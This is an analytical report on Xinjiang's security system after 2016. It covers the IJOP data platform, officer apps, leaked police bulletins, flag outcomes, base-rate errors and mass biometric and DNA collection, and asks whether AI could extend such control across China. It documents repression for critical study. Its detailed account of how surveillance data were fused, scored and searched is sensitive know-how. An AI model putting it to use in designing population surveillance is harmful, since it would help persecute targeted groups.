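# Xinjiang's security system after 2016, and whether AI could extend it to all of China

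## Xinjiang before and after August 2016

Xinjiang is a region of desert, mountain and oasis in the far northwest of China. It covers 1.66 million square kilometers and borders eight countries. Just over 26 million people live there. About 13 million of them are Turkic Muslims, meaning Uyghurs, Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and other mostly Muslim peoples who speak Turkic languages. Most of the rest are Han, China's majority ethnic group. From August 2016 the regional authorities built a security system to watch and control this whole population. It combined a police data platform, street-corner police posts, the collection of biometric data, mass hiring and internment camps. How the work was divided between machines and people bears on whether advanced AI could make it affordable to extend such a system to all 1.4 billion people in China.

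The Qing empire made the territory a province in 1884 and named it Xinjiang, which the present government translates as "land newly recovered." *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office, traces Chinese rule back to 60 BCE. Separatists declared an East Turkistan republic in 1933 and again in 1944, but neither lasted long. The People's Republic took control in 1949 and set up the Xinjiang Uygur Autonomous Region in 1955. Autonomous status gives the minority peoples certain formal rights, but the region's most powerful official is its Communist Party secretary, whom Beijing appoints. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps operates alongside the regional government. It began in 1954 with 100,000 garrison troops who farmed the land and guarded the border.

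### From the 2009 riots to "Strike Hard"

On July 5, 2009, ethnic riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital. China's State Council Information Office put the toll at 197 dead and more than 1,700 injured in *The Fight Against Terrorism and Extremism and Human Rights Protection in Xinjiang* (2019). James Leibold, in *The Spectre of Insecurity* (2019), reconstructs the party's response from speeches, local government reports and state media. The scale of the violence shocked the leadership and exposed how thin the region's security was. In April 2010 the party removed the region's long-serving party secretary, Wang Lequan, partly to placate Han residents. His successor, Zhang Chunxian, promised to rule with both a soft and a hard hand. He used money from Beijing to pursue rapid economic growth, and his security measures included special police units in the cities and at least one uniformed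 officer in every village.

The violence got worse. In April 2013 three community workers on a home visit in Kashgar prefecture came upon people making explosives, and 15 people died in the attacks that followed. That October, attackers drove a jeep full of gasoline into a crowd beside Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing two. In March 2014 a group with knives killed 31 people at the railway station in Kunming, in southwestern China. On May 22 attackers drove two vehicles into an Urumqi street market and set off a bomb, killing 39. These are official figures, and outsiders can rarely check them. The government says 16 people died in an attack on a coal mine in September 2015, while Leibold writes of 50 murdered Han miners.

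Xi Jinping, who had become party leader in late 2012, took charge of Xinjiang policy himself. In December 2013 he announced a new strategic plan that put stability ahead of growth. Two months later Zhang began sending 200,000 party officials to live in villages in rotation over three years. Their orders included gathering intelligence. In spring 2014 Xi declared a nationwide campaign against terrorism, and in Xinjiang the "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" followed. The government reports that from 2014 to early 2019 the region arrested 12,995 terrorists and punished 30,645 people for illegal religious activities.

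Re-education already existed in these years, but on a small scale. Officials in Turpan identified 3,152 people as at risk of extremism and by August 2014 had declared 3,087 of them reformed. Yining county selected 2,435 and reported success with nearly all of them by the end of the year. Leibold calculates that the targets made up about 1 percent of local Uyghurs in each place. Officials usually worked to persuade them one-on-one, outside the farming season.

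Other officials thought the problem was far bigger. In early 2015 the party secretary of the regional justice department said extremism had infected 30 percent of villagers in southern Xinjiang, and a year later an Urumqi sociologist put the share at 20 percent. Whether or not either figure had any basis, anyone in power who believed it would have to conclude that one-on-one persuasion could never reach enough people.

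### Chen Quanguo

In August 2016 the party replaced Zhang with Chen Quanguo. *Chen Quanguo* (2017) traces his career. Adrian Zenz, who studies Chinese government recruitment, wrote it with Leibold for the Jamestown Foundation. Chen, a former soldier from a poor family in rural Henan, rose through the party there under Li Keqiang, later China's premier, and then held high office in neighboring Hebei. In 2011 the party sent him to run the Tibet Autonomous Region, where riots had broken out three years earlier.

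Within two months of arriving in Tibet, Chen introduced the convenience police station, a small street-corner post from which officers patrol and check one zone. By August 2012 Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, had 161 of them, no more than 500 meters apart, and by 2016 the region had over 700. The stations built on grid management, which divides a city or village into small zones and makes staff in each one responsible for knowing its residents. Beijing had tried out grid management in 2004, and Chen added a police post to each zone. Staffing them required more police, and Tibet advertised 12,313 policing jobs between autumn 2011 and 2016, more than four times as many as in the preceding five years. Many of the recruits were Tibetans whom Chen paid to watch other Tibetans.

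This looked like a success to the leadership in Beijing. About 150 Tibetans set themselves on fire in protest at Chinese rule, but only eight did so in the region Chen governed, and none there after 2012, while unrest continued in Tibetan areas of neighboring provinces. Chen was also among the first senior officials to call Xi the "core" of the leadership. In Xinjiang he repeated in one year the program that had taken five years in Tibet, and the region advertised more than 90,000 security jobs in his first twelve months.

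Chen set a five-year schedule to stabilize the region in the first year, consolidate in the second, return to normal in the third, and reach "comprehensive stability" by the fifth. The camps came about six months after the police build-up began. On February 14, 2017, three Uyghurs with knives killed five people near Hotan, in the south. The regional justice department then ordered "concentrated transformation" centers across southern Xinjiang, and in March and April officials began sending thousands of people to them.

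### Why the policy turned

Scholars disagree about what drove the change. In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression*, Greitens, Lee and Yazici (2020) date the shift to early 2017, when the party escalated collective detention, re-education and pressure on Uyghurs overseas. They argue that the likely trigger was a new belief among Chinese leaders that Uyghurs were joining Islamic militant groups in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, which made China seem more vulnerable to terrorism. Because this argument is about what leaders believed, it can hold even if the actual threat was small.

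Leibold's explanation begins earlier, with events inside China. He argues that after the riots in Lhasa and Urumqi, many in the party stopped believing that China could keep its minorities loyal by accommodating them. In 2011 the academic Hu Angang and the counterterrorism specialist Hu Lianhe called for a "second generation" of ethnic policies, which would replace separate identities and group rights with a melting pot. Moderate officials warned that this would cause unrest. Xi publicly backed the existing system in 2014 but leaned toward the reformers, and he held that economic growth alone would not produce unity. Hu Lianhe later took a senior post in the party department that handles minorities, and in August 2018 he defended the camps before a United Nations committee. On this reading, the party aimed to remake a people, out of a fear that Leibold calls irrational.

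The government describes its policies in Xinjiang as preventive. In its 2019 white paper, it calls separatism the soil in which extremism and terrorism grow, and argues that the state must therefore act before anyone commits a serious crime, through jobs, schooling, legal education and what it calls vocational training centers. In its 2025 white paper, it adds that there have been no attacks for many years and presents stability and development as a single achievement. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Condemns White Paper Whitewashing 70 Years of Repression of Uyghurs* (2025) rejects this account and describes a step-by-step elimination of Uyghur language and heritage.

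The government's own list of attacks fits its counterterrorism explanation badly. The incidents it describes involved about 120 deaths in 2014, 16 in 2015 and 2 in 2016, so deaths on the list had been falling for two years when the largest expansion of control began. The list is only a selection, and a defender could reply that the Strike Hard campaign had worked and that fighters returning from Syria would have undone its progress. But counterterrorism also fails to explain whom the authorities targeted. Local lists of warning signs included giving up alcohol or tobacco, growing a beard, and buying dumbbells for no apparent reason. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) found that much, perhaps most, of the behavior the police system treated as suspicious had no clear connection to terrorism or extremism.

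Fear of foreign militants may well explain why the crackdown escalated in early 2017, but not why it targeted so many people. Leibold's account explains that better. His claim that control provokes resistance, which then prompts more control, is less well supported. *Securitization and Repression in Xinjiang* (2022), a book chapter that compares data on Uyghur violence with security spending, finds that more violence did not systematically follow repression. It also judges the increases in spending excessive and inefficient, which is hard to reconcile with a measured response to a threat.

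*Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide*, a critical reply to Greitens and her coauthors, argues that the label a scholar chooses determines which facts seem to matter. Someone studying a counterterrorism policy will ask whether it picked its targets well, while someone studying the destruction of an indigenous people will ask about language, religion and family. The objection is fair for questions of motive, but how the system works and what it costs can be studied under either label.

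### The four tasks of control

Near-total control is a state's ability to continuously observe, sort, check and coerce nearly every resident of an area. In principle, it does not require computers. Human Rights Watch compares Xinjiang's limits on movement with those of the Mao era, when the state tied people to the place where they were registered and police could detain anyone found elsewhere. The newer system was more selective because the economy needed most workers to move freely. To be selective, the state has to know a lot about each person, which takes four kinds of work.

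The first step is observing people. A record of how much electricity a household uses goes to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system that pools data on Xinjiang's residents. The second is sorting people by suspicion. The IJOP compares the household's use with what it treats as normal and notifies officials to investigate if the figure is too high. The third is checking in person, when an officer visits to ask about the electricity, or stops someone and goes through their phone. Byler's *Imprisoning the open air* describes a Kazakh woman whom police detained in Urumqi in May 2017. A scan of her smartphone showed that she had been in touch with a Uyghur woman in Kazakhstan, and she then telephoned the woman to please her interrogators. The fourth is coercing people, which ranges from small restrictions to prison. One of the milder restrictions was that people in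 southern Xinjiang needed a written permit to visit a relative in a nearby village.

The same task can be done by a machine in one place and a person in another. Electricity records arrive without a home visit, but officials visited families to ask whether they owned exercise equipment. The difference matters because software that sorts one million people can sort ten million at modest extra cost, whereas visiting ten times as many homes takes roughly ten times as many people. Any assessment of the Xinjiang system, or of an attempt to extend it, therefore needs to establish whether people or machines did each task.

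### What the evidence can show

No outsider has been able to inspect the system freely, so knowledge of it comes from several kinds of partial record. The most plentiful are official papers, such as speeches, directives and local work reports. These are good evidence of what leaders wanted and ordered but poor evidence of results, because the officials who write them have strong reason to report success. They sometimes reveal more than those officials intended, as with the Turpan and Yining figures.

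Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that officers used to communicate with the IJOP, and hired the Berlin security company Cure53 to reverse engineer it. The code and screens showed what information officers had to enter and what they were instructed to investigate. But the researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could not learn how many people the system had flagged or how often officers followed its instructions.

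Procurement records show what the authorities bought and from whom. Notices for the IJOP, for instance, name a subsidiary of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. Procurement records do not prove that the equipment worked or that anyone used it. Budgets show how fast spending grew, but China's published category for domestic security leaves out some agencies, and the totals do not separate spending on cameras from spending on guards.

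Job adverts are the best guide to how many people the system needed, but they overstate hiring because some posts went unfilled. Zenz and Leibold's Jamestown Foundation article reports that Urumqi filled 90 percent of its convenience police station posts in 2016, while some similar drives elsewhere in 2017 filled only 38 to 41 percent. Their count leaves out the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, and the Ministry of State Security, so it understates the size of the security forces.

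Satellite images can date a building and show its walls and watchtowers, but not how many people are inside or why. To learn that, researchers depend on testimony from former detainees and residents, nearly all of whom had to leave China before they could speak safely. Human Rights Watch changed the names of the people it interviewed and withheld where they came from, which protects them but makes their accounts harder to check. People who got out may differ from those who did not, so their accounts are strong evidence that something happened but weak evidence of how common it was.

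## The police data platform

After the 2009 riots, officials in Xinjiang met in secret to work out what the police had missed. For *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, Kang (2025) interviewed three engineers who worked for the regional government at the time. They said the officials concluded that police had overlooked the danger signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs they regarded as separatists and extremists. Banks, railways, phone companies and the police all kept records, but no one could search them together. The regional government set out to merge them, and officials demanded complete information on every suspicious person and on relatives going back three generations.

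The IJOP came several years later. Police began posting procurement notices for it in August 2016, the month Chen Quanguo arrived, and Kashgar prefecture seems to have been among the first places to use it regularly. The notices list the China Electronics Technology Group subsidiary as the supplier, but Kang traces the platform's software to Landasoft, a Shanghai company that once sold IBM's police analysis program, i2, to the Xinjiang police. Leaked emails show that Landasoft then based its own product on i2. Both accounts may be right, since a system this large can have several suppliers, but outsiders do not know exactly how Xinjiang's police databases are connected.

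### What went in

Much of the platform's data was collected automatically. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018), the organization's first study of the platform, drew on procurement notices, official reports and interviews. Cameras, some with face recognition or night vision, covered places that police considered sensitive, including supermarkets, schools and the homes of religious figures. "Wifi sniffers" picked up the unique address of each phone or computer in range. Checkpoints sent in license plates and ID card numbers, and gated communities sent data from their visitor systems. The platform also drew on existing records of vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal cases. Human Rights Watch later learned from the officers' app that the platform also received electricity readings and details of parcel deliveries.

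People supplied the rest of the data. Officials on home visits entered each family's details, its "ideological situation" and its relations with the neighbors. One interviewee told Human Rights Watch that officials would report a household for owning many books unless someone there had a good reason, such as being a teacher. In 2017 an Urumqi businessman had to fill out a form for the IJOP that had questions about whether he was a Uyghur, how many times a day he prayed, which mosque he used and whether he had been to any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

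The platform used national ID numbers to combine all this into one file per person. Xinjiang residents had to show their ID cards at checkpoints, when buying a knife and when filling a gas tank, and each use created a record with their ID number. Cars and phone accounts were also registered under an ID number. A computer can therefore assemble a person's history by matching numbers, which takes little computing power and no artificial intelligence. But the method works only if people use their own cards, phones and cars, which probably explains why so many of the platform's flags concerned people who did not.

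### Missions and feedback forms

The best evidence of how officers used the IJOP is a phone app that Human Rights Watch reverse engineered, version 2.1.2.7762, dated November 20, 2017. The first version came out in December 2016 and was available in public app stores for a time, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*. The researchers had no password, so they could recreate only some of the screens. For others, they read the source code, which contained the menus and a few made-up examples. A person who knew the app recognized the screenshots.

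Officers used the app to enter personal data, report anything suspicious and receive orders. The data included a person's blood type, their height in centimeters and the color of their car. For someone stopped on the street or held in a political education camp, where the authorities detain people without trial for indoctrination, officers also had to choose from a menu of 36 "person types" that called for special attention. The app also listed 51 network tools as suspicious, including virtual private networks, which people use to get around censorship. Most of the 51 were foreign messaging services such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram. Some of the app's warning signs had an obvious link to violence, such as being related to someone who had died setting off a bomb, but others were as minor as not socializing with neighbors and often avoiding the front door.

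The orders, called "investigative missions," began when the central system flagged someone. The officer's phone showed a name, an ID number and the problem. One made-up example in the code concerns a man who has repeatedly appeared in "inappropriate locations" and seems strongly religious. Officials were supposed to act on a flag the same day. They then completed a feedback form, mostly by choosing from menus. For high electricity use, the explanations they could choose included new appliances, renovation, farming, and tools with no reasonable domestic use. At the end of most forms, the officer had to state whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

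The flags covered a wide range of ordinary activity. The system could raise one when it lost track of a phone, car or ID card, or when someone moved away from their registered home or stayed abroad too long. Many flags concerned a person's relatives. Officials could visit someone because a family member had opened a new phone account or had left the country three days earlier.

The IJOP flags drivers who buy gas for a car registered to someone else, such as a man who has borrowed his brother's car. Since July 2016, gas stations in Xinjiang have had equipment at the entrance that reads license plates, and drivers have to swipe an ID card before filling up. If the driver's ID doesn't match the registered owner's, the IJOP reports a "mismatch between the person and the vehicle." An officer then has to find out why, pick a reason from a menu and decide whether the matter is suspicious. Human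 Rights Watch could not recreate this form, but the options on a similar one for cars picked out at checkpoints include borrowing from family and an unfinished transfer of ownership. For the checkpoint form, the officer also searches the car for forbidden items, looks for suspicious software on phones and records the ID and phone numbers of anyone else in the car, so one borrowed car can bring several more people to the attention of the police. If the officer finds the explanation unconvincing, the driver faces a police interrogation and possibly a camp.

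The study describes a similar case involving a phone, though it does not include a driver who went through all these steps. An official called the mother of a young woman named Aylin and asked how long she had had her number. She said 11 years. He said she was lying and it was seven, and she was so frightened that she hung up. She then got a new SIM card using her son's ID. Two days later the authorities detained her and her son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

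### Scoring the officers

The app also monitored the officials who used it. It recorded their location whenever they submitted information and scored how well they completed their tasks. Their superiors could use it to assign work and follow progress. Poor performance was dangerous, above all for officials from ethnic minorities, because the campaign also detained officials whom the party thought disloyal. In 2018 a civil servant named Liu Yuliang had to help arrest a young police officer in his village. Liu told Kang that the officer had forced many people into the camps before the system flagged him.

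Officials under this pressure took shortcuts. One who had carried out IJOP missions told Human Rights Watch (2020) that when the system lost track of a villager, officers would visit and prompt him by asking whether he had been working in the fields and had not gone anywhere. If he agreed, they entered that and closed the case. The official added that there were too many missions to do them all seriously, and that by mid-2019 nobody was doing the work properly.

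Invented checks counted toward the score for completing tasks just as real ones did, so invented answers went into people's files along with real ones. The police knew of a similar problem with tips. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), based on a leaked Urumqi police database, found that the authorities were trying to weed out "filler" tips, which officers and residents had submitted to raise their numbers.

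### Simple rules

Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the IJOP seemed to run on conditional statements like "if a, then b." For example, if the driver of a car was not its owner, police were to investigate the driver. The researchers could not see how the central system analyzed its data, so they left open whether it also used more advanced methods.

Internal documents also support these findings. In November 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published four June 2017 bulletins on the IJOP. They came from a regional party command and carried handwritten orders from Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, found that they matched the official templates exactly. The Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news."

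*Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that a search for people who had opened and closed an account at least three times with the same ID card found 4,122. *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) reports that the platform compared 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Zapya, a phone app for sharing files, with police lists and found 40,557 people with "harmful tags." Local officials had to investigate each of them and report back within three days. Among them, the bulletin lists 26,602 criminal detainees and 3,925 unauthorized imams, but only 32 people who had joined terrorist organizations.

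Both searches required only counting and comparing lists. The risk scores Kang describes were hardly more complicated. Administrators often started people at 100 points and deducted points for having a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur.

Little in the bulletins supports Mulvenon's claim to ICIJ that the IJOP was a "cybernetic brain" that used machine learning in place of human judgment, though that may be what its designers hoped for. There is better evidence for a gradual change afterward. The anthropologist Darren Byler told The Intercept that documents from 2018 and 2019 showed growing automation, especially in face recognition. Police in one Urumqi precinct scanned 935 faces in a week. Face recognition uses machine learning to identify people, but the police still needed a rule to decide whether a person was dangerous.

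Software like this is easy to reproduce elsewhere. According to a procurement document from January 2020, the company that supplied the IJOP built another in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for 281 million yuan, or nearly $43 million. Human Rights Watch could not establish how police there used it. The Xinjiang version, at least in 2017, does not seem to have been linked to police systems in the rest of China. When a car or ID card went missing, officers could choose "left Xinjiang" as the explanation, an option they would not have needed if the platform could follow people across the country.

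### How well it sorted

Chinese authorities describe these systems as sophisticated and predictive, and claim that they target criminals precisely. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime and does not target any particular ethnicity. Human Rights Watch found Xinjiang police crediting the IJOP with two successes, both modest: they had caught a petty thief and someone involved in an unlawful financial transaction.

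The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) is the fullest record of what happened to people after the platform flagged them. From June 19 to 25, 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, two-thirds of them in Kashgar. Officials sent 15,683 to "education and training," meaning the camps, and criminally detained 706. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and could not for the moment detain another 5,508. The figures are not exact, since the prefecture totals add up to 200 more than 24,412 and the outcomes add up to 419 fewer.

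About 64 percent of the people flagged that week went to a camp, and fewer than 3 percent became suspects in a criminal case. The bulletin has no category for people whom officers investigated and cleared. Even if the 419 people it leaves unaccounted for had all been cleared, they would make up less than 2 percent of the total. It is far more likely that officers were not clearing people than that nearly every flag was correct, because the bulletin's explanations for the cases that did not end in detention are mostly practical. Some people had moved away, or had phones and ID cards in other names. Some were dead, and other people were using their documents. The bulletin also describes officials and university students as "difficult to handle."

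The Aksu list, a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people titled "List of IJOP Trainees," gives the reasons for individual detentions. A source in Xinjiang passed it to Radio Free Asia in late 2018. Human Rights Watch showed it to Uyghurs abroad, who recognized 18 names as those of close relatives. Human Rights Watch also found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on the messaging service WeChat, mostly with profiles that fitted Uyghurs from Aksu.

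The IJOP had flagged one woman on the list for "links to sensitive countries." She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the list gives their length to the second. When Human Rights Watch called the number, her sister answered. Another woman was on the list because she had visited Kashgar once and spent one night in Hotan, both in 2013. One man was on it because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Other reasons included using a phone number in someone else's name, repeatedly switching off a phone, and being "born after the 1980s."

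The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in about 10 percent of cases, and did not accuse any of these people of committing, plotting or supporting violence. Only about a fifth of them, or roughly 40 people on the whole list, had downloaded or shared forbidden material themselves, and the others were listed because of a relative. The list covers only part of one prefecture. It gives each reason in a sentence or two, so officials may have known things they did not write down, though they had every incentive to record the most serious accusation they had.

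Phone search records allow a different kind of test because they include people on whom police found nothing. Human Rights Watch (2023) analyzed another part of the database that The Intercept had obtained. Police kept a master list of about 50,000 photos, videos and audio files that they considered violent or terrorist, and identified each by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Jingwang Weishi, an app that Urumqi police forced residents to install, calculated hashes for the files on a phone and reported any that matched the list.

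Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times and found matching files on about 1,400 of them, or roughly one in 860. Of the roughly 1,000 different files it matched, 57 percent were common religious material, including readings of every chapter of the Quran. About 9 percent of the files had violent content, and 4 percent called for violence. Of the 1,400 phones, 42 percent contained violent or gruesome material, which could include, for example, footage of a killing by a Mexican drug cartel. Only 4 percent, or about 56 phones, had files calling for violence, though the true number may be higher because Human Rights Watch could not identify some of the files on nearly half of the 1,400 phones.

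The matching was probably very accurate, since two different files almost never produce the same hash. But the list of files it searched for included a documentary about the Tiananmen Square massacre and two episodes of a Chinese travel show that referred to the war in Syria, so even accurate matching would pick out the wrong people.

So few phones may have matched partly because the searches had frightened people into deleting what they had, as the government could argue. The Intercept reports that some residents switched to older phones to avoid the checks. If so, the searches worked as a deterrent but gave police very little information about whom to suspect. Searches by hand were no more productive. In one week of 2018, officers at 40 convenience police stations in the Qidaowan precinct plugged 2,057 phones into a scanning device known as an "anti-terrorism sword" and reported no suspects.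 About 30,000 people lived in the area.

### Why even a good test would fail

More accurate software would still have flagged mostly innocent people, because terrorists are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang were plotting attacks, and that a test could judge plotters and innocent people alike with 99 percent accuracy. It would catch 990 of the plotters, but it would also flag 1 percent of the other 12,999,000 people, or 129,990. Only about one in every 132 people flagged would be a plotter.

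| Accuracy of the test | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 990 | 129,990 | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 12,999 | 7% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 1,300 | 43% |

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The figure of 1,000 plotters is invented, but the problem remains with a larger one. The government reports arresting 12,995 terrorists over about five years. Even if there were that many plotters, a 99 percent accurate test would flag ten innocent people for each real plotter. The leaked documents contain no evidence that the IJOP was anywhere near that accurate.

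The usual remedy for false positives is a second test. If the officers who followed up each flag were also right 99 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent of the software's, only about 1,300 of the 129,990 innocent people flagged would remain under suspicion. The visits and feedback forms could have served as this second test if officers had been free to disagree with the computer, but in 2017 they were not. Nureli Abliz, one of the engineers who spoke to Kang, said officers were told that "computers cannot lie" and that the IJOP's targets were "absolutely correct." When the system flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist who had visited her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss at first thought it was a mistake. After looking her up in the IJOP, he told her she would end up in the camps, and she was later sent there.

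Later, officers made the opposite error. The official who described the leading questions to Human Rights Watch said that when the IJOP first came into use, the police and the village committee would take away anyone whom officers marked as suspicious. Afterward, officers rarely marked anyone. Urumqi police reports from 2018 also show officers clearing people, including a young woman investigated because a school friend was studying at Stanford. A flag that led to a camp in the summer of 2017 might lead only to a short conversation two years later. Officers' orders and fatigue seem to have mattered more than anything the software detected.

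### Whether the planners wanted accuracy

The base-rate calculation counts each innocent person flagged as a failure, but the people who ran the campaign may not have seen it that way. Abliz said they thought it better to seize thousands of innocent people than to let one criminal escape. Two work reports that Human Rights Watch found use the slogan that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken." According to Bulletin No. 20, anyone officers could not clear of suspicion was to go into "concentrated training" for further screening, which put the burden of proof on the suspect. Six former officers and administrators told Kang about arrest quotas. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch also described quotas, and said officers met them by detaining drunks, lazy people and neighbors who argued.

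Planners who believed extremism was widespread would have expected an enormous number of flags and seen nothing wrong with them. In 2015 the regional justice official said that extremism had infected 30 percent of southern villagers. If that share held for all 13 million Turkic Muslims, a 99 percent accurate test would flag about 3.9 million extremists and only 91,000 other people, so 98 percent of its flags would be correct. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was useful in itself, because people who cannot tell what will get them into trouble are afraid all the time.

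This view of the campaign contradicts the official claim of precision and fits the evidence much better. If the authorities meant to detain a large part of a population, they hardly needed a platform to predict who was dangerous. The IJOP gave them a steady supply of names, each with a reason attached. Maya Wang, who led the app study, calls predictive policing in Xinjiang a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf."

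The planners cared about some errors. Landasoft's engineers hurried to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly rated high-risk. The party command worried most about losing track of people. For *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), the platform searched for people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign citizenship and applied for Chinese visas, and found 637 who had entered China in the past year. It confirmed that 75 were still in the country but could not determine whether the other 562 were, partly because they might have more than one identity. Officials had to check the cases one by one because the system tracked people by card number and lost anyone who travelled on a different card.

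## Biometric collection

The IJOP lost track of many people who borrowed an ID card or left their own at home, but a fingerprint or an iris is much harder to swap. In February 2017 the Xinjiang government authorized a Population Registration Program, which linked each resident's biometric data to their ID number. The working guidelines, which Human Rights Watch found on Aksu city's website and translated, required officials to collect photographs, fingerprints, iris scans, blood types and DNA from everyone aged 12 to 65. The age limits did not apply to "focus personnel," people the authorities consider a threat to the regime, or to their immediate families.

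Party officials and police officers took the photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. They carried the equipment from house to house or had residents come to a central collection point. Where phones had no signal, they could keep the data on the device or on paper and upload it later. Each collector had to sign for the data, so superiors would know who was responsible for a mistake. Health workers took the blood during a free annual check-up called Physicals for All. They sent the county police each person's blood type and a card with a blood sample, which the police used to make a DNA profile.

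The guidelines do not mention voice samples, but police collected them by other means. Human Rights Watch (2017) found that Xinjiang police bureaus bought voice collection systems in 2016 and that passport applicants had to supply a voice sample. Nearly all the former detainees interviewed for Amnesty International's *Medical examinations and biometric data collection* had given biometric data, often at a police station before they went to a camp. This almost always included a voice recording and a handwriting sample.

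### The free check-ups

Physicals for All began in autumn 2016. The first round took more than four months and covered 17.5 million people, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2017). Xinhua reported 18.8 million for 2017, and its *Xinjiang spends 4b yuan on universal health checkups* (2019) reports 17.49 million for 2018. That makes about 53.8 million check-ups in a region of roughly 25 million people, so many residents must have gone every year.

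None of these figures is a count of DNA samples. The check-ups were open to infants and the elderly, whom the guidelines mostly excluded. The first round also ended before the Aksu government sent the guidelines to its lower offices in July 2017, although residents told Radio Free Asia that it already included DNA collection (*Uyghurs Forced to Undergo Medical Exams, DNA Sampling*). Emile Dirks, who studies Chinese policing for Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, says only that the samples from Xinjiang number in the millions (*Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region from 2016–2022*, 2022). State media claimed that the first round reached more than 90 percent of the region's residents, but 17.5 million is closer to 70 percent.

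The Xinjiang government denies that the check-ups collect DNA. The denial is hard to believe, because the guidelines assign DNA collection to county health bureaus and specify which police offices should receive the blood cards. Several local governments issued their own versions of the guidelines, and Tiemenguan's raised the minimum age for DNA collection to 14. These documents prove what the authorities ordered, but not that every county carried it out.

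The check-ups also provided real health care. Xinhua interviewed a 65-year-old Uyghur man who learned his height and weight at his first check-up. Health officials said the first round had found problems in 800,000 blood samples and sent more than 20,000 patients to the hospital. Other residents saw little sign of medical care. Tahir Imin, a 38-year-old Uyghur, gave blood and fingerprints and had his face scanned and his voice recorded, but nobody checked his heart or kidneys. When he asked for the results, staff told him he had no right to ask and could go to the police. His account appears in *China uses DNA to track its people. The US is helping*, SBS's reprint of a 2019 New York Times article by Sui-Lee Wee.

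The government says the check-ups screen a poor region for disease and create digital health records. It justifies the registration program by citing "scientific decision-making," poverty relief and social stability. The government may well be sincere about the health aims. Tibet has run annual check-ups with blood tests since 2012, and Dirks found no clear indication that security is the main purpose of Tibet's check-ups. But sending blood cards to the police was not necessary for treating patients.

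### Whether people could refuse

Official media stressed that the check-ups were voluntary, but a newspaper in Ili reported in June 2017 that officials had to "work hard to convince" anyone unwilling. A Uyghur man from Kashgar told Human Rights Watch that his neighborhood committee had demanded that residents attend, and that staying away would have looked like a "thought problem," or political disloyalty. A farmer in Kashgar prefecture, however, told Radio Free Asia that his family was happy to have free check-ups.

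People who missed a check-up still had to deal with the police later, because the guidelines required officers to make sure a person's biometric record was complete before handling any household registration business. This included enrolling in a public school and applying for a passport. The rule also covered people from Xinjiang who lived elsewhere in China, and the guidelines contain no way to opt out.

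Officially, all of this applied to Han residents too. The New York Times found that security staff forced minorities to submit to data collection and generally ignored the Han. That may be true of the police, but the check-ups must have included millions of people who were Han or from other groups, because they covered at least 17 million people a year and Xinjiang has only about 13 million Turkic Muslims.

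### What the data lets police do

The simplest use of biometric records is to verify an identity. A person at a gate presents a card, and a machine makes one comparison, between their face or iris and the record for that card number. Identifying an unknown face in a crowd is harder, because the machine has to compare it with everyone on file. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Someone using another person's card would get through the gate one time in a million, but a search of 25 million records for a single face would produce about 25 false matches. Searching a list of 10,000 wanted people would produce a false match about once in every hundred searches.

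Both uses are well documented in Xinjiang. In Amnesty International's *Like we were enemies in a war*, residents describe checkpoints where they had to scan their ID and then their face or iris. Police records from Urumqi show that officers routinely used face recognition. Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* that the iris database had room for up to 30 million people, more than live in the region, so it seems to have been built for everyone. Fingerprints and irises could also reveal that one person holds two identities, a problem the IJOP could not solve in its search for people with foreign citizenship. It is a reasonable guess that Xinjiang's police used them this way.

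Software can identify an unknown speaker by comparing a recording with voice samples on file. Police in the eastern province of Anhui tested a system that monitored phone calls live, recognized a known scammer and alerted officers, who cut off the call. The system came from iFlytek, which also supplied Xinjiang's voice collection equipment. iFlytek says on its website that the laboratory it shares with the police ministry has helped solve cases in Xinjiang, but the evidence for live call monitoring comes from Anhui. An expert told Human Rights Watch in 2017 that such a system could search at most 50 phone lines at once for one voice, but that limit is too old to be a guide to current systems.

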